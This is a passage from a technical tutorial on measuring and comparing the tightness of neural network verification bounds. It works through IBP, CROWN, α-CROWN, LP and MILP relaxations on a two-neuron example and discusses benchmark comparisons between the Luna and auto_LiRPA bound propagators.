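# How to measure and compare the tightness of neural network verification bounds

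## What a verification bound is and what it means for one to be tighter

Neural network verification means proving what a neural network can and cannot output. Unlike testing, which runs the network on a sample of inputs, verification covers every input in some region, usually an infinite set. The most studied property is robustness, which for an image classifier means giving the same answer after every pixel has shifted by some small amount. Ordinary classifiers often lack it. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image, known as adversarial perturbations, can change the answer. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that defences that looked successful when published have often later failed against a new class of attack.

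Finding the true worst case is an NP-complete problem for the most common type of network. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, can need several hours for a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Many verifiers therefore compute a bound instead, a number that provably lies on the pessimistic side of the true worst case. Two verifiers can return very different valid bounds for the same network, and the one closer to the true worst case is tighter. Tightness matters because a loose bound can leave a true statement unproved.

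### The margin and the two numbers around it

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the result z. In much of the verification literature, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

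Suppose a network classifies an input correctly, and each coordinate of that input can move by at most ε, the perturbation radius, so that the allowed inputs form a box. The margin m is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, so a ten-class problem has nine margins. The smallest value of m anywhere in the box is m*. If m* is positive for every rival, the prediction is the same throughout the box and the input is robust. Other properties reduce to the same form. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows how to turn any "and/or" combination of linear conditions on the outputs into extra layers at the end of the network, so that a single output has to stay positive. The sign of the minimum is enough to decide whether the property holds, and a positive minimum also gives the margin by which it holds. A network,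 an input region and a property together make one instance, usually with a time limit.

Nobody can read m* off the weights of a large network, so measurement closes in on it from both sides. A verifier supplies a lower bound L and an attack supplies an upper bound A:

L ≤ m* ≤ A

The left inequality usually comes from a relaxation. The verifier replaces the exact input-output curve of each nonlinear unit with a simpler set, usually one with straight edges, that contains the whole curve. The relaxed problem therefore includes every behaviour of the network, plus some the network cannot produce. The minimum over this larger set can only be lower or equal, which is the basic inequality in the framework of *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019). The right inequality is easier to obtain, because every point in the box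 has a margin of at least m*, so the margin at any point is a valid A. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) observes that heuristic search is enough. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point, steps repeatedly in the direction that lowers the margin, and moves the point back into the box whenever it leaves.

A positive L proves the property. A negative A disproves it, because the attack has found a counterexample. If L is negative and A is positive, the question stays open, and we can't tell from the two numbers alone which one is poor. Even on small networks, a strong attack can miss a counterexample that exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an image of an eight for which PGD failed to find a counterexample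 at radius 0.1, despite running 200 steps from each of 10 random starts. Exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify the image as a two.

A verifier is sound if whatever it proves is true, which for a lower bound means that L never exceeds m*. An unsound verifier can report an L above m*, which looks tighter but is wrong. A verifier is complete if it settles every instance given enough time. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" however long it runs, because it bounds an approximation of the network and more time does not make the approximation exact. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier under a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of its queries, though a longer limit raises the fraction.

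### A network small enough to solve by hand

Two inputs and two hidden neurons are enough to make the main verifiers disagree. Let x1 and x2 each lie in [−ε, ε], and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), m = 1 − h1 − h2.

The values entering the two ReLUs are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. We can find the exact range of m by checking the signs of z1 and z2.

- If both are negative or zero, both neurons output zero and m = 1.
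- If both are positive, then h1 + h2 = z1 + z2 = 2·x1, so m = 1 − 2·x1, which is at least 1 − 2ε.
- If only z1 is positive, m = 1 − x1 − x2, again at least 1 − 2ε. The case where only z2 is positive is its mirror image.

The true range is therefore [1 − 2ε, 1] and m* = 1 − 2ε, which the network reaches everywhere on the edge x1 = ε. The worst margin is 0.4 at ε = 0.3, so the input is robust, but it falls to −0.2 at ε = 0.6, so the input is no longer robust.

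PGD reaches m* on this network unless it starts in the wedge where x1 is below −|x2|, which is a quarter of the box. Both neurons output zero in the wedge, so the margin is flat, and an attack that starts there has no slope to follow and returns A = 1. From anywhere else in the box, the slope leads to the edge x1 = ε, and A equals m*. Attacks use restarts to avoid this kind of failure. With ten independent random starts, the chance that all of them land in the wedge is about one in a million.

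### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a separate interval for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues put its cost at about two ordinary forward passes. Here z1 and z2 each range over [−2ε, 2ε], so h1 and h2 each range over [0, 2ε], and the worst combination of the two intervals gives

m ∈ [1 − 4ε, 1].

The lower bound is too low by 2ε because no single input makes both h1 and h2 equal 2ε. The neuron h1 reaches 2ε only at the corner (ε, ε), and h2 reaches it only at (ε, −ε). Once each neuron has its own interval, the calculation no longer uses the fact that they share inputs.

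The IBP bound also depends on how one treats the last layer. Suppose the margin above came from two class scores, 1 + h1 for the correct class and 2·h1 + h2 for the rival. Computing an interval for each score separately shows that the correct class scores at least 1 and the rival at most 6ε, so the margin is at least 1 − 6ε. Subtracting the formulas before computing intervals cancels one copy of h1 and brings the bound back to 1 − 4ε. Gowal and colleagues recommend merging the last layer with the property in this way, and the rest of the example does so.

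### CROWN and α-CROWN

CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps some of the shared information by working with linear functions instead of intervals. (DeepPoly is an equivalent method under another name.) It needs an interval [l, u] for the input of every hidden neuron. These are the intermediate bounds, and in this example l = −2ε and u = 2ε. If such an interval lies wholly on one side of zero, the ReLU is a straight line there and needs no relaxation. If it straddles zero the neuron is unstable, and CROWN encloses the ReLU between two lines:

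- above, the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), which here is z/2 + ε;
- below, a line through the origin, αz, with a slope α anywhere between 0 and 1.

It then substitutes these lines backward from the output to the inputs. The sign of each coefficient decides which line to use. Both hidden neurons enter m with a minus sign, so a lower bound on m needs the upper lines:

m ≥ 1 − (z1/2 + ε) − (z2/2 + ε) = 1 − 2ε − x1 ≥ 1 − 3ε.

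The improvement on IBP comes from the step where z1 + z2 collapses to 2·x1 and x2 cancels. An upper bound on m needs the lower lines:

m ≤ 1 − αz1 − αz2 = 1 − 2α·x1 ≤ 1 + 2αε.

CROWN therefore gives [1 − 3ε, 1 + 2αε]. The slope α affects only the upper bound in this network. Zhang and colleagues use a fixed rule that sets α to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise. Here u = |l|, so α = 1 and the upper bound is 1 + 2ε, although m never exceeds 1.

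α-CROWN removes the fixed rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, observe that every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so one can treat the slopes as adjustable parameters and improve them by gradient steps, clipping any value that leaves the allowed range. With separate slopes α1 and α2 for the two neurons, the upper bound works out at 1 + 2ε·max(α1, α2). Gradient steps push both slopes to zero, and the result is [1 − 3ε, 1]. The best slopes for an output's lower bound are in general not the best for its upper bound, so Luna, an implementation that LeCates and Wu (2026) present in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, optimizes the two sides in separate passes with separate slopes.

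### The triangle LP, MILP, and branch and bound

The triangle LP is a linear program, a minimization of a linear function under linear constraints. It lets each unstable neuron use both natural lower lines at once, where CROWN must choose one:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z/2 + ε.

These constraints define a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU curve over the interval. For the lower bound on m, adding the two upper constraints gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2ε ≤ 3ε, so the margin is at least 1 − 3ε. The program reaches this value at x1 = ε, x2 = 0, where both z's equal ε and the triangle allows h1 = h2 = 1.5ε, while each ReLU in the true network outputs ε. For the upper bound, h ≥ 0 gives m ≤ 1. The range is therefore [1 − 3ε, 1], the same as α-CROWN's. No method that relaxes each ReLU separately can give a tighter range from the same intermediate bounds, a limit that Salman and colleagues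 call a convex relaxation barrier.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) gets past that limit by adding a variable a that may only be 0 or 1 and records whether the neuron is on. In the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, with the numbers of this example, the constraints on each neuron are

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ 2εa, h ≤ z + 2ε(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0, so the encoding is exact and the solver returns [1 − 2ε, 1] if it finishes. The same constraints give the relaxation when a can take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits on h and halving the sum eliminates a and leaves h ≤ z/2 + ε, which is the top edge of the triangle.

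Branch and bound finds the exact answer by splitting the instance into parts, bounding each part with a fast method, discarding the parts it has settled, and splitting the rest again. The overall bound is the worst bound among the parts. Suppose the fast method is CROWN and the first split is on the sign of z1. Where z1 is negative, h1 = 0 and the bound rises to 1 − 2ε. Where z1 is positive, h1 = z1 exactly, but relaxing h2 still loosens the bound by ε, so it stays at 1 − 3ε. The first split therefore does not improve the overall bound. Splitting the second part on the sign of z2 removes the remaining relaxation and raises the overall lower bound to 1 − 2ε.

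Whether branch and bound is complete depends on the method used to bound each part. Xu and colleagues prove that it is incomplete with plain bound propagation, which does not enforce the conditions that define each part. The upper bound in the example has the same weakness. In the part where z1 and z2 are both positive, m = 1 − 2·x1. Over the whole box, this expression reaches a maximum of 1 + 2ε at x1 = −ε, but this part contains only points with x1 above zero, where m is below 1. A linear program does enforce those conditions, so Xu and colleagues restore completeness by calling one when propagation stalls or when no unstable neuron remains to split.

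| Verifier | Range for m | Lower bound at ε = 0.3 | Lower bound at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | [1 − 4ε, 1] | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| CROWN with slope α | [1 − 3ε, 1 + 2αε] | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| α-CROWN | [1 − 3ε, 1] | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Triangle LP | [1 − 3ε, 1] | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| MILP, or complete branch and bound | [1 − 2ε, 1] | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The input is robust at both radii. At 0.3 every verifier except IBP proves it, and at 0.4 only the exact ones do.

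### Two meanings of "tighter"

The statement "CROWN is tighter than IBP" can mean that CROWN's bound is at least as good as IBP's on every instance, which is called dominance. Dominance is a mathematical claim that can be proved, or refuted by a single counterexample. The statement can also mean that CROWN's bound is better on average over a chosen collection of instances. Only measurement can establish this, and the result depends on the collection as well as the verifiers.

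The two-neuron network shows that neither CROWN nor IBP dominates the other. With the default slope α = 1, CROWN's lower bound is better than IBP's by ε and its upper bound is worse by 2ε. The upper bound matters even though robustness depends only on the lower bound, because changing the sign of the property swaps the two. For example, suppose the property is that δ + h1 + h2 is always positive, with the same hidden neurons and some small positive δ. IBP proves this because neither neuron can be negative. CROWN with α = 1 gives a lower bound of δ − 2ε, so it fails whenever δ is at most 2ε. In a deeper network, both bounds on a hidden neuron also affect later relaxations.

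There are two ways to recover dominance. The crude way is to run both methods and keep the tighter bound on each side, which is sound because both bounds are. The other is to choose CROWN's lines carefully. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that IBP is a special case of CROWN in which every line is horizontal, and that CROWN is never looser than IBP if each of its lines is at least as close to the ReLU as IBP's horizontal one over the whole interval. For an unstable neuron this means α = 0, which gives [1 − 3ε, 1] in the example. The underlying argument, which appears in *Fastened CROWN* (2019), is that closer lines shrink the set over which CROWN minimizes, so the minimum cannot fall.

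We can't use that argument to rank α = 0 against α = 1, because the line h = z lies above the line h = 0 for positive z and below it for negative z. Neither line is closer to the ReLU for every z, so either can give the tighter bound. For the output 1 + h1 − (x1 + x2), where a skip connection carries the inputs directly to the end, α = 1 gives the exact lower bound of 1, while α = 0 gives only 1 − 2ε.

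Beyond this point, the comparison has to be measured rather than proved, and Lyu and colleagues got different results on different networks. On an ordinarily trained classifier of handwritten digits, the default rule usually gave tighter bounds than the provably safe choice α = 0. They then tested a CIFAR-10 image classifier trained to minimize a loss built on IBP bounds. Full CROWN needed too much memory for this network, so they used variants that need less. One of them, CROWN-IBP, uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN only for the last step. With the default rule, it left 85.66% of images unproved, against 70.10% for plain IBP, and the mean lower bound on the margin was −12.0, against 2.13 for IBP. With α = 0, it left 70.01% unproved, which is better than IBP, as the theorem requires, but only slightly.

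Proofs of dominance also depend on conditions that are easy to omit from a summary. With the best slopes, α-CROWN matches the triangle LP exactly, provided both start from the same intermediate bounds. This condition always holds in the two-neuron network, because interval bounds are exact for the first layer. In deeper networks, the slopes also affect the intermediate bounds, so tuning the slopes can tighten the relaxation itself. The LP has to keep the intermediate bounds fixed, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. In a run that Xu and colleagues plot, α-CROWN becomes tighter than the LP built on the original intermediate bounds within its 200 gradient steps, but an LP rebuilt on the improved bounds is slightly tighter still. Which method is tighter on that instance therefore depends on which intermediate bounds the LP uses.

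The looseness of a given relaxation varies just as sharply between instances. Bunel and colleagues use a toy network very close to the one above, with inputs in [−2, 2] and output y = −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2), and the task is to prove y > −5. IBP gives y ≥ −8, which is too loose to prove this. CROWN's two upper lines are the same chords that loosened the bound by ε in the two-neuron example. Here they have opposite slopes, so their input terms cancel and leave y ≥ −4, the exact minimum.

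When two programs run the same algorithm, there may be no theorem showing that one gives tighter bounds than the other. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the established implementation of α-CROWN, on 11 benchmark sets from the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Both programs ran 20 gradient steps with the same learning rate. On CPUs, Luna's average output interval was narrower on five sets, equal on four and wider on two. LeCates and Wu attribute at least some of the differences to the optimization reaching different local optima. Luna was a little tighter on average over these benchmarks, but this doesn't guarantee that it will be tighter on another network.

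Several quantities can be used to make such a comparison. Output width is the distance between a verifier's upper and lower bounds, while relaxation area and hidden-layer bounds measure the looseness introduced inside the network. The gap is the distance from a bound to the exact minimum or, where that can't be computed, to the value found by the best attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs a verifier can prove robust at a stated radius, and certified radius is how large the box around an input can grow before the proof fails.

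## The width of the output bounds

The output width of a verifier is its upper bound minus its lower bound, U − L, on some output of the network. If both bounds are sound, the interval [L, U] contains every value that the output takes over the input region, and a narrower interval gives a more precise estimate of that range. Width is easy to compute for any network that the verifier can handle, because it doesn't require an attack or an exact answer for comparison. *DualApp* (2022) uses width to define tightness, calling a set of relaxations the tightest for an output neuron if it gives that neuron the most precise output range.

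A network with several outputs has a width for each, and studies combine these widths differently. LeCates and Wu average them. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) adds them up, so the total grows with the number of outputs.

The one-sided alternative to the width is L, the lower bound on the margin. L is enough for robustness, which depends only on that bound, but some other questions require both bounds. For example, some of the networks that Fingerhut and colleagues study predict the next state of a physical system, and finding which states the system can reach requires both a lower and an upper bound on the output.

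### When width and the lower bound disagree

In the two-neuron network, where m = 1 − h1 − h2 and both inputs lie in [−ε, ε], the two measures rank IBP and CROWN in opposite orders.

| Verifier | Range for m | Width | Excess at the bottom | Excess at the top | Lower bound at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | [1 − 4ε, 1] | 4ε | 2ε | 0 | −0.2 |
| CROWN, α = 1 | [1 − 3ε, 1 + 2ε] | 5ε | ε | 2ε | 0.1 |
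| CROWN, α = 1/2 | [1 − 3ε, 1 + ε] | 4ε | ε | ε | 0.1 |
| α-CROWN | [1 − 3ε, 1] | 3ε | ε | 0 | 0.1 |
| Exact | [1 − 2ε, 1] | 2ε | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The width of each interval is the true width, 2ε, plus the excess at each end. CROWN with α = 1 gives a wider interval than IBP, but most of its excess is at the upper end, which doesn't affect a robustness proof. At ε = 0.3, CROWN's interval is 1.5 wide and IBP's is 1.2, but only CROWN proves the input robust.

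A verifier proves the property whenever its width is smaller than m0, the margin of the unperturbed input. That input belongs to the region, so m0 cannot exceed U, and L is at least m0 minus the width. L is therefore positive when the width is smaller than m0. A verifier with a larger width may or may not prove the property. Here, for example, m0 = 1, and CROWN succeeds at ε = 0.3 with a width of 1.5.

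In this network, the slope α does not affect the lower bound, so a program that starts from α = 1 and tunes its slopes only for that bound ends with a width of 5ε. If it tunes them for both bounds, the width is 3ε and the robustness verdicts are the same. Luna lets the user choose which bound to optimize, so a reported width means little unless the report also states that the program tuned both, as it did in LeCates and Wu's comparison.

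IBP can also produce narrower intervals than CROWN on trained networks. Fingerhut and colleagues built networks that subtract one monotone subnetwork from another (in a monotone network, raising an input never lowers an output). With eight layers, IBP's intervals were on average 5% wider than the range found by sampling, and CROWN's were 26% wider. With four layers, CROWN's intervals were narrower, at 13% compared with 17% for IBP, but that difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. α-CROWN's intervals were within 0.3% of the sampled range at both depths. We shouldn't expect the same ranking of IBP and CROWN on ordinary networks, because this architecture suits IBP unusually well. A monotone subnetwork takes its extreme values at two opposite corners of the input box, and IBP finds both exactly, so only the final subtraction loosens the result.

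### Scale

Multiplying the last layer of the two-neuron network by 10 changes the margin to 10 − 10·h1 − 10·h2 and makes every width ten times larger. IBP's width goes from 4ε to 40ε, and the exact width from 2ε to 20ε. The network still predicts the same class for every input, and every verifier reaches the same verdict, because multiplying a bound by 10 does not change its sign. A width of 3 may therefore be excellent for one network and useless for another. The size of the lower bound depends on scale in the same way.

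Adding a constant to the margin can change the verdict without changing any width. If the margin rises by 0.3 everywhere, IBP's lower bound at ε = 0.3 goes from −0.2 to 0.1 and the proof succeeds. The verdict depends on how far the output lies from zero as well as on the width, which measures how uncertain the verifier leaves the output.

Dividing the lower bound by m0 is one simple correction, provided the network classifies the unperturbed input correctly. This cancels the factor of 10 and keeps the bound's sign.

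### Scores, margins and the last layer

Width also depends on which output quantity one chooses to bound. Suppose the margin comes from two class scores that both contain the term 10·x1, carried to the last layer by a skip connection:

correct class: 1 + 10·x1

rival class: h1 + h2 + 10·x1

The extra term cancels when we subtract the scores, so the margin is still 1 − h1 − h2, but it does not cancel if a verifier bounds each score separately and then subtracts the bounds.

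| Verifier | Width of correct score | Width of rival score | Margin from separate score bounds | Margin bounded directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 20ε | 24ε | [1 − 24ε, 1 + 20ε] | [1 − 4ε, 1] |
| α-CROWN | 20ε | 23ε | [1 − 23ε, 1 + 20ε] | [1 − 3ε, 1] |
| Exact | 20ε | 22ε | [1 − 22ε, 1 + 20ε] | [1 − 2ε, 1] |

Even if each score's range is exact, subtracting the scores' bounds gives a lower bound on the margin of only 1 − 22ε, far worse than the one IBP computes for the margin directly. The subtraction pairs the lowest correct score, at x1 = −ε, with the highest rival score, at x1 = ε, but no input has both values of x1. The shared term also makes differences between verifiers look smaller. IBP's interval is twice as wide as the exact one for the margin, but only 9% wider for the rival score.

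The remedy is the merging step that the two-neuron example already uses, which folds the property into the last layer before computing any bounds. If the last layer computes y = Wh + b, and the vector c has 1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere, then the margin is

cᵀy = (Wᵀc)ᵀh + cᵀb.

This is a single linear layer whose weights are the differences between two rows of W. Gowal and colleagues show that bounding it directly is at least as tight as bounding the scores first. For IBP, we can calculate the improvement one neuron at a time. Suppose a neuron's interval has half-width r and its weights in the two scores are a and b. Bounding the scores separately lowers the margin by r(|a| + |b|), while folding lowers it by r|a − b|. Folding therefore improves the bound by 2r times the smaller of |a| and |b| if the weights have the same sign, and makes no difference if they have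 opposite signs. In the example, the neuron is x1, with r = ε and both weights equal to 10, so folding improves the bound by 20ε.

Bounding the score differences directly takes little extra computation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes that a propagation method can bound the difference for every rival class while computing the hidden-layer bounds only once. Folding the differences into the last layer has become routine, and *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) assumes a merged last layer when it describes IBP. In auto_LiRPA, the user supplies a matrix C, which usually maps the class scores to margins, according to the tool's *API Usage* page. Luna reads such a matrix from the property file and appends it to the network as another layer. If the file contains no output property, Luna uses the identity matrix and bounds each raw output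 separately, so the widths it reports can be for margins in one run and raw scores in another.

Gowal and colleagues also measured the effect of folding during training, where IBP bounds are part of the loss. They trained classifiers of handwritten digits for a perturbation radius of 0.4, ten times for each setting. Folding cut the median proved bound on the error rate from 30.09% to 26.21% for their small network, but only from 18.32% to 18.03% for their large one. They evaluated all of these networks with folding, so the improvement comes from training with a tighter bound. They attribute the smaller effect to the larger network's greater capacity, which lets it adapt until its bounds are tight even without folding.

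Some comparisons still use score widths. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) plots the intervals of all ten class scores over 100 inputs for two methods on two networks. MaxLin, which chooses its upper lines for a block of the network together, gives narrower intervals than Ti-Lin, which chooses the tightest lines for each neuron. A method with narrower score intervals does not necessarily give tighter bounds on the margins. In the example above, CROWN with α = 1 gives a wider interval for the rival score than IBP does (25ε against 24ε), but a better lower bound on the margin after folding.

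### Luna and auto_LiRPA

LeCates and Wu's comparison of Luna with auto_LiRPA shows how much widths can differ between two programs that run the same named algorithm. The 2025 competition had 16 benchmark sets in its regular track, and the study uses the 11 that Luna supports, with 2,004 instances in all. The networks range from about 100 parameters to 67 million. Both programs used a learning rate of 0.5 for their 20 steps, with a limit of 300 seconds per instance, and otherwise kept their default settings. These are the average widths behind Luna's CPU record of five sets narrower, four equal and two wider:

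| Benchmark set | Instances | Luna | auto_LiRPA | Luna relative to auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| metaroom | 100 | 0.16 | 0.16 | equal |
| cersyve | 12 | 4.27 | 4.38 | −2.5% |
| cifar100 | 200 | 4.63 | 4.62 | +0.2% |
| malbeware | 150 | 5.42 | 5.42 | equal |
| safenlp | 1,046 | 18.82 | 18.82 | equal |
| collins_rul_cnn | 62 | 35.80 | 35.98 | −0.5% |
| linearizenn | 60 | 43.44 | 48.53 | −10.5% |
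| sat_relu | 98 | 58.99 | 58.99 | equal |
| tllverifybench | 32 | 207.98 | 213.18 | −2.4% |
| acasxu | 184 | 867.42 | 882.90 | −1.8% |
| cora | 60 | 12,073.43 | 12,067.97 | +0.05% |

On a GPU, the intervals were narrower in six cases, equal in four and wider in one. This count differs from the CPU count partly because the CPU averages leave out instances that either program failed to finish. Except on linearizenn, a set of networks that approximate controllers, the widths differ by at most a few per cent. The study does not report how many properties each program proved, so we can't tell whether the narrower intervals changed any verdicts.

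The differences are possible because programmers can implement "α-CROWN" in several ways. The most important choice is whether to tune the slopes used for the hidden neurons' bounds as well as those used for the output. Xu and colleagues tune both, and the developers of the α,β-CROWN verifier use the name in the same sense in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). Luna also tunes both. It keeps a separate set of slopes for each backward pass, including the passes that bound hidden neurons, and updates all of them in the same gradient step. But auto_LiRPA tunes only the last layer's bounds by default, according to its documentation page *Bound Options*. If LeCates and Wu ran a version with this default, their study compares joint tuning with a more limited procedure, and some of Luna's advantage comes from that setting. The choice can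 matter a good deal. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) found that even the triangle LP performs better with jointly tuned hidden-layer bounds than with CROWN's. The choice makes no difference in a plain network with one hidden layer, such as the two-neuron example.

During joint tuning, Luna's loss contains only output bounds, so a gradient step may loosen a hidden neuron's bound if that tightens the output bounds. The looser bound can make more neurons unstable in the next iteration and worsen the result. Luna therefore stores the best bound found so far for each hidden neuron and uses it whenever the new one is worse. The gradient still flows through the new bound. Otherwise, a replaced bound would pass back a zero gradient, and its slopes could not recover. By default, auto_LiRPA keeps the slopes and bounds from the best iteration, but it starts saving them only in the second half of the run.

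Other defaults affect the path of the optimization:

- **Learning rate.** In auto_LiRPA the rate shrinks by a factor of 0.98 at each iteration, so a starting value of 0.5 falls to about a third by the end of 20 iterations. Luna also lowers its rate after every step. Equal starting rates do not guarantee equal steps.
- **Shared slopes.** A memory-saving option in auto_LiRPA makes all the hidden neurons of a layer share one set of slopes when the program computes their bounds. The documentation warns that this loosens the result slightly. The option is off by default.
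- **What the loss adds up.** Both programs tune the sum of the bounds over all output quantities. If those quantities depend on the same hidden-layer bounds, the sum can improve while one margin gets worse, and a quantity with a large scale has more influence on the sum.

Plain CROWN, which does no tuning, is also ambiguous, because the documentation offers five rules for the lower line of an unstable ReLU. Three of them set the slope to 0, to 1, or to the slope of the upper line. In the two-neuron network, these three rules give widths of 3ε, 5ε and 4ε, respectively, with the same output lower bound.

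LeCates and Wu name joint tuning and the stored hidden-layer bounds among the main reasons for the differences in width. They did not switch these features off one at a time, so their experiment shows that the two programs differ but not how much each feature contributes.

### Averaging over instances

Luna's average widths range from 0.16 on metaroom to about 12,000 on cora, so a mean over all 11 sets would be almost meaningless. The mean is 1,210.9 for Luna and 1,212.8 for auto_LiRPA, a difference of 0.15%, but about 90% of each figure comes from cora, which has 3% of the instances. Multiplying the last layer of the metaroom networks by a million would make metaroom dominate the mean instead, without changing any verdict.

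Dividing Luna's width by the other program's removes the scale, because both programs bound the same output of the same network. The geometric mean is better than the ordinary mean for averaging these ratios. If one program's interval is twice as wide as the other's on one instance and half as wide on another, the geometric mean of the ratios is 1, but the ordinary mean is 1.25 whichever program is in the denominator, so each program looks worse than the other. The geometric mean of the 11 ratios is 0.984, so Luna's intervals are 1.6% narrower by this measure, and linearizenn alone accounts for about three fifths of the effect. The median ratio is exactly 1, so the typical benchmark set shows no difference, though a few sets show a small or moderate one.

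These ratios still compare averages within each set, where instances can also differ greatly in scale. It is better to compute a ratio for each instance and report the median and the spread. The choice of weighting also matters, because counting every instance equally gives more than half the weight to one set of small text classifiers, safenlp, which contains 1,046 of the 2,004 instances.

The ratio of two verifiers' widths shows which is tighter, but not whether either is tight. Dividing each width by the width of the true output range shows how tight each one is. In the two-neuron network, the normalised width is 2 for IBP, 2.5 for CROWN with α = 1 and 1.5 for α-CROWN, regardless of ε and of any factor multiplying the last layer. The true range of a larger network is usually too hard to compute, so Fingerhut and colleagues estimate it by running the network on sampled inputs. Sampling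 can miss the extremes but cannot overshoot them, so the estimated range is never too wide and the ratio never understates the looseness. If all verifiers share the same samples on a given instance, any error in the estimate multiplies their ratios by the same factor and doesn't change their order.

Normalising matters most when the networks differ. Fingerhut and colleagues added a penalty on interval width to the training loss of a network that models a system of tanks. With no penalty, the interval was 1.88 times as wide as the sampled range. A penalty weight of 0.01 reduced the ratio to 1.000 with almost no loss of accuracy. At a weight of 1.0 the ratio was still 1.000, but the network's R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, had dropped from 0.9999 to 0.8646. Once an interval matches the true range, it can shrink further only if the network's output varies less, and anyone comparing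 raw widths would mistake that for a gain in tightness.

Total variation, the sum of all a function's rises and falls, is another sensible denominator. Fingerhut and colleagues bound a function by writing it as the difference of two non-decreasing parts and bounding each part separately. Their example is f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, whose true range is [0, 1]. Writing f as x − 2·max(x − 1, 0) gives the interval [−2, 2], of width 4, while writing it as min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0) gives [−1, 1], of width 2. They prove that no such decomposition can give an interval narrower than the function's total variation, which is 2 here. The second interval is therefore the tightest this method can give, although it is twice as wide as the true range. Dividing by the total variation measures only the looseness that a better decomposition could remove, rather than all the looseness relative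 to the true range.

Normalised widths can be misleading when the true width is close to zero. Suppose a verifier returns widths of 0.05 and 11 on two instances whose true widths are 0.01 and 10. The ratios are 5 and 1.1, and their mean of about 3 is dominated by the instance whose output barely moves. Dividing the sum of the returned widths by the sum of the true widths gives 1.10, which depends almost entirely on the wide instance. With many instances, the median ratio avoids both problems.

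A scatter plot with one point per instance and one program's width on each axis shows patterns that an average cannot. In LeCates and Wu's plot for acasxu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the two programs' widths are nearly identical wherever they exceed about 1, but the points spread out below that. The narrow instances belong to two properties about close encounters, where the competing outputs lie close together. LeCates and Wu suggest that the optimization is more sensitive to implementation details there because the gradients are small. These instances have the largest relative disagreements, but they barely affect the set's mean widths, 867 and 883. An instance with both widths below 1 can change the difference between the means by less than 1/184, or about 0.005, and the means differ by 15.5. Luna's 1.8% advantage on this set therefore comes from the wide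 instances, where the programs nearly agree.

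## Relaxation area and hidden-layer bounds as measures of tightness

An output interval is wider than the true range because the verifier replaces the curve of each unstable neuron with a larger set. One could therefore try to measure tightness at each neuron by how much larger the set is, usually using the area between the upper and lower lines of the relaxation. Minimizing this area is a useful rule of thumb for choosing the lines, but a smaller area at every neuron doesn't guarantee a tighter bound on the output.

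### The area of a ReLU relaxation

Suppose the input z of a ReLU ranges over [l, u], with l negative and u positive. CROWN encloses the ReLU between a chord above and the line αz below. The two lines are α|l| apart at the left end of the interval and (1 − α)u apart at the right end, so they bound a trapezoid of area

½(u − l)(α|l| + (1 − α)u).

The area is linear in α, so its minimum lies at one end of the allowed range. If u is larger than |l|, the best slope is 1 and the area is ½|l|(u − l). If |l| is larger, the best slope is 0 and the area is ½u(u − l). *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) states as a theorem that this choice gives the smallest area that one upper and one lower line can enclose.

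Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) choose the slope this way in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, which introduced DeepPoly. The triangle relaxation has a smaller area, ½|l|u, but it needs two lower lines per neuron, and backward substitution would have to follow every combination of them. A later neuron that sums p unstable neurons with positive weights would have 2^p lower constraints. DeepPoly therefore keeps only the lower line that leaves less area.

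The minimum-area rule helps on average. Zhang and colleagues compared it in the CROWN paper with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the chord. Fast-Lin's area is |l|u, and the minimum-area choice can cut this by up to half when the interval is lopsided. CROWN's certified radius, averaged over 100 images, was 19% to 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer digit classifier and 26% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network.

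In the two-neuron network, where m = 1 − h1 − h2, l = −2ε and u = 2ε, the area is a poor guide to the output width:

| Relaxation | Area per neuron | Range for m | Output width |
|---|---|---|---|
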